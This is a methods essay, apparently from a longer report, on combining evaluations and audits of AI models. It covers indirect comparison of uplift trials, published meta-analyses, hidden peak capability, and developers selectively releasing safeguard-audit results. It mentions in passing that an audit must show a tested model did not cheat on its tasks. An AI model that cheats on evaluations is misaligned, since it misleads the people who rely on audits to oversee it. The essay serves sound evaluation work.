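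The result is useful for tracking general progress, but it is a poor substitute for a shared audit target. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested different models with different scaffolds, and the formula has no term for these differences. The formula also reduces each model to one number, even though Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Because Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages instead of single tasks, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

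### Indirect comparison through a shared comparator

Two uplift trials can be linked if their control groups had the same resources. Suppose Teams J and K each give 100 beginners a chatbot and give another 100 the same search engine with AI answers blocked.

| | With the chatbot | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team J, Chatbot X | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Team K, Chatbot Y | 18% | 10% | 8 points |

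Comparing 50 with 18 percent directly would be a mistake, since the control groups show that Team J's beginners did better, or had easier tasks, even without a chatbot. An indirect comparison subtracts one difference from the other:

- X's advantage over Y = (X − control) − (Y − control) = 20 − 8 = 12 points
- its variance = variance of Team J's difference + variance of Team K's difference

The 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 28 points. Because the variances add, two equally precise trials need about four times as many participants in total as one direct trial of X against Y to reach the same precision.

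The comparison also assumes that Chatbot X would have added 20 points in Team K's trial. This could be wrong if the teams' participants, tasks or time limits differ in ways that change how much a chatbot helps. The control groups' different success rates give reason to doubt the assumption, and the choice of scale adds to that doubt. X raised the success rate by a factor of 1.67 and Y by a factor of 1.8, so Y looks better when the analyst compares ratios instead of point differences. If the chatbots' ranking depends on the scale, the analyst should report the two trials side by side.

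### How published syntheses handled mismatched targets

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who work with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The experiments measured different outcomes, including speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, with a correction for small samples.

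They analyzed results with different comparators separately. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone, so part of the contrast may reflect differences between the experiments that did and those that didn't. Averaging all the results together would have hidden this contrast.

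Vaccaro and colleagues accounted for dependence with a three-level model, which allows for variation between experiments and between results from the same experiment. They also adjusted the standard errors for groups that shared a control. Heterogeneity remained very high, with an I² of about 93 percent for the first comparison and 94 percent for the second. They acknowledge that this limits what the averages imply for any particular use, and that putting results on a common scale doesn't make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy.

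In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven studies with 12 usable comparisons between language models and people. When a study had several outcomes, they chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. This rule is sensible and repeatable, but it can't create a shared target. The pooled outcomes still ranged from whether people complied to how persuasive they thought a message was, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was practically zero (*g* = 0.02), with an I² of 76 percent. This average may combine cases in which models are more persuasive with cases in which they are less so, which makes "language models are as persuasive as people" a poor summary of the result.

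Hölbling and colleagues then tried to explain the variation between studies. No single factor was significant, but the model, the type of conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82 percent of it. This is weak evidence, because an analysis with three groups of models, two types of conversation and three subjects requires estimating up to six numbers from 12 results. The close fit could be partly due to chance.

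In *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) pooled 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of tweets, and got an average of 80 percent. But the same accuracy can mean different things in different studies. If 80 percent of the tweets in a dataset are positive, a program that labels every tweet positive scores 80 percent. The number of categories also matters, because guessing between two is easier than guessing among ten. Rohde and colleagues tried to adjust for twelve features of the studies, some of which the papers didn't report. The model with the best balance of fit and simplicity explained only about a third of the variation between studies. They conclude that accuracy needs to be normalised and that studies should publish a confusion matrix, which counts how often items in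 each true category received each label.

These syntheses cover many systems, and none pools repeated audits of a single system. Their methods for handling dependence also apply to audits, but their standardised scales are less suitable because a regulator deciding about a threshold needs a success rate on known tasks, which *g* doesn't provide.

### When an average is the wrong answer

Pooling can hide the best performance a model can achieve. Suppose five teams test the same model on 100 tasks each, and each team builds its own prompts and tools. Four teams find success rates of 8, 9, 10 and 12 percent, and the fifth finds 45 percent. The simple average is about 17 percent. The common-effect formula gives about 12 percent, because the 45 percent result has the largest sampling variance and so gets the least weight. A random-effects model would pull the fifth team's result towards the rest.

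If the fifth team's result is sound, it still shows that the model can solve about 45 percent of such tasks with the right elicitation, or at least 36 percent after allowing for sampling error. The other four results show only that four other approaches didn't achieve this.

Routine checks for outliers can make the problem worse. Vaccaro and colleagues reran their main analysis without 49 unusual experiments out of 451, and the average fell from 0.53 to 0.45. This is good practice when estimating an average, but in a search for the most a model can do, it would remove the result the search is meant to find.

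A conclusion that depends this much on a single result needs strong documentation. The fifth team should publish its full transcripts and show that it tested the same model as the other teams, that the model did not cheat, and that it did not tune its prompts on the test tasks. It should then try to reproduce the result on new tasks, ideally with another team running the same scaffold. If these checks support the result, the report should present it first, as a lower bound on the model's capability. The report should also include the four lower results, because they suggest how much skill an attacker would need.

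### Selective publication and control over release

Only released results can be pooled. Suppose 22 teams each test a model's safeguards with 200 harmful requests, and the true failure rate is 10 percent. By chance, about ten teams will find a rate below 10 percent. If the developer allows only those ten to publish, their pooled failure rate will be about 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 9 percent that excludes the true rate. The published results will also agree unusually well, so I² will probably be zero.

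Meta-analysts usually look for missing studies with Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects. It would find nothing here, because all 22 audits have the same size. The test can also disagree with other methods. It detected this pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with people alone and in Hölbling and colleagues' data, but another method, trim-and-fill, estimated that neither was missing any studies. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle whether studies are missing. Hölbling and colleagues cite advice to use such tests only with at least ten results, which is more than most audited models will have.

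The analyst's rules can also leave results out. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, while Hölbling and colleagues also included preprints because the field moves fast. For audits, a peer-review rule would exclude most of the evidence, which appears in reports from institutes, nonprofits and developers. Hölbling and colleagues also had to drop four studies because they couldn't get the missing figures from the researchers. If developers whose models do badly publish fewer details, an analyst who excludes incomplete reports will make models look better than they are.

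Developers influence this evidence because they decide who gets early access, to which version and on what terms. They also publish results that nobody else has checked. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. The lower figure is encouraging, but it covers public benchmarks, not unpublished confidential audits.

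The best protection is for the outside body that registers the teams' plans to publish its list before testing starts, naming the team, system and target of each audit. Contracts should let auditors publish at least the target, the number of runs and the main result, even if the tasks must stay secret. With such a list, a reader of the ten favourable audits would know that 12 others were missing and could work out how much they might change the pooled rate. For example, if those 12 had found an average failure rate of 12 percent, the rate over all 22 would be about 10 percent. Without the list, an analyst should describe the pooled figure as the average of the released audits, not as the model's failure rate.
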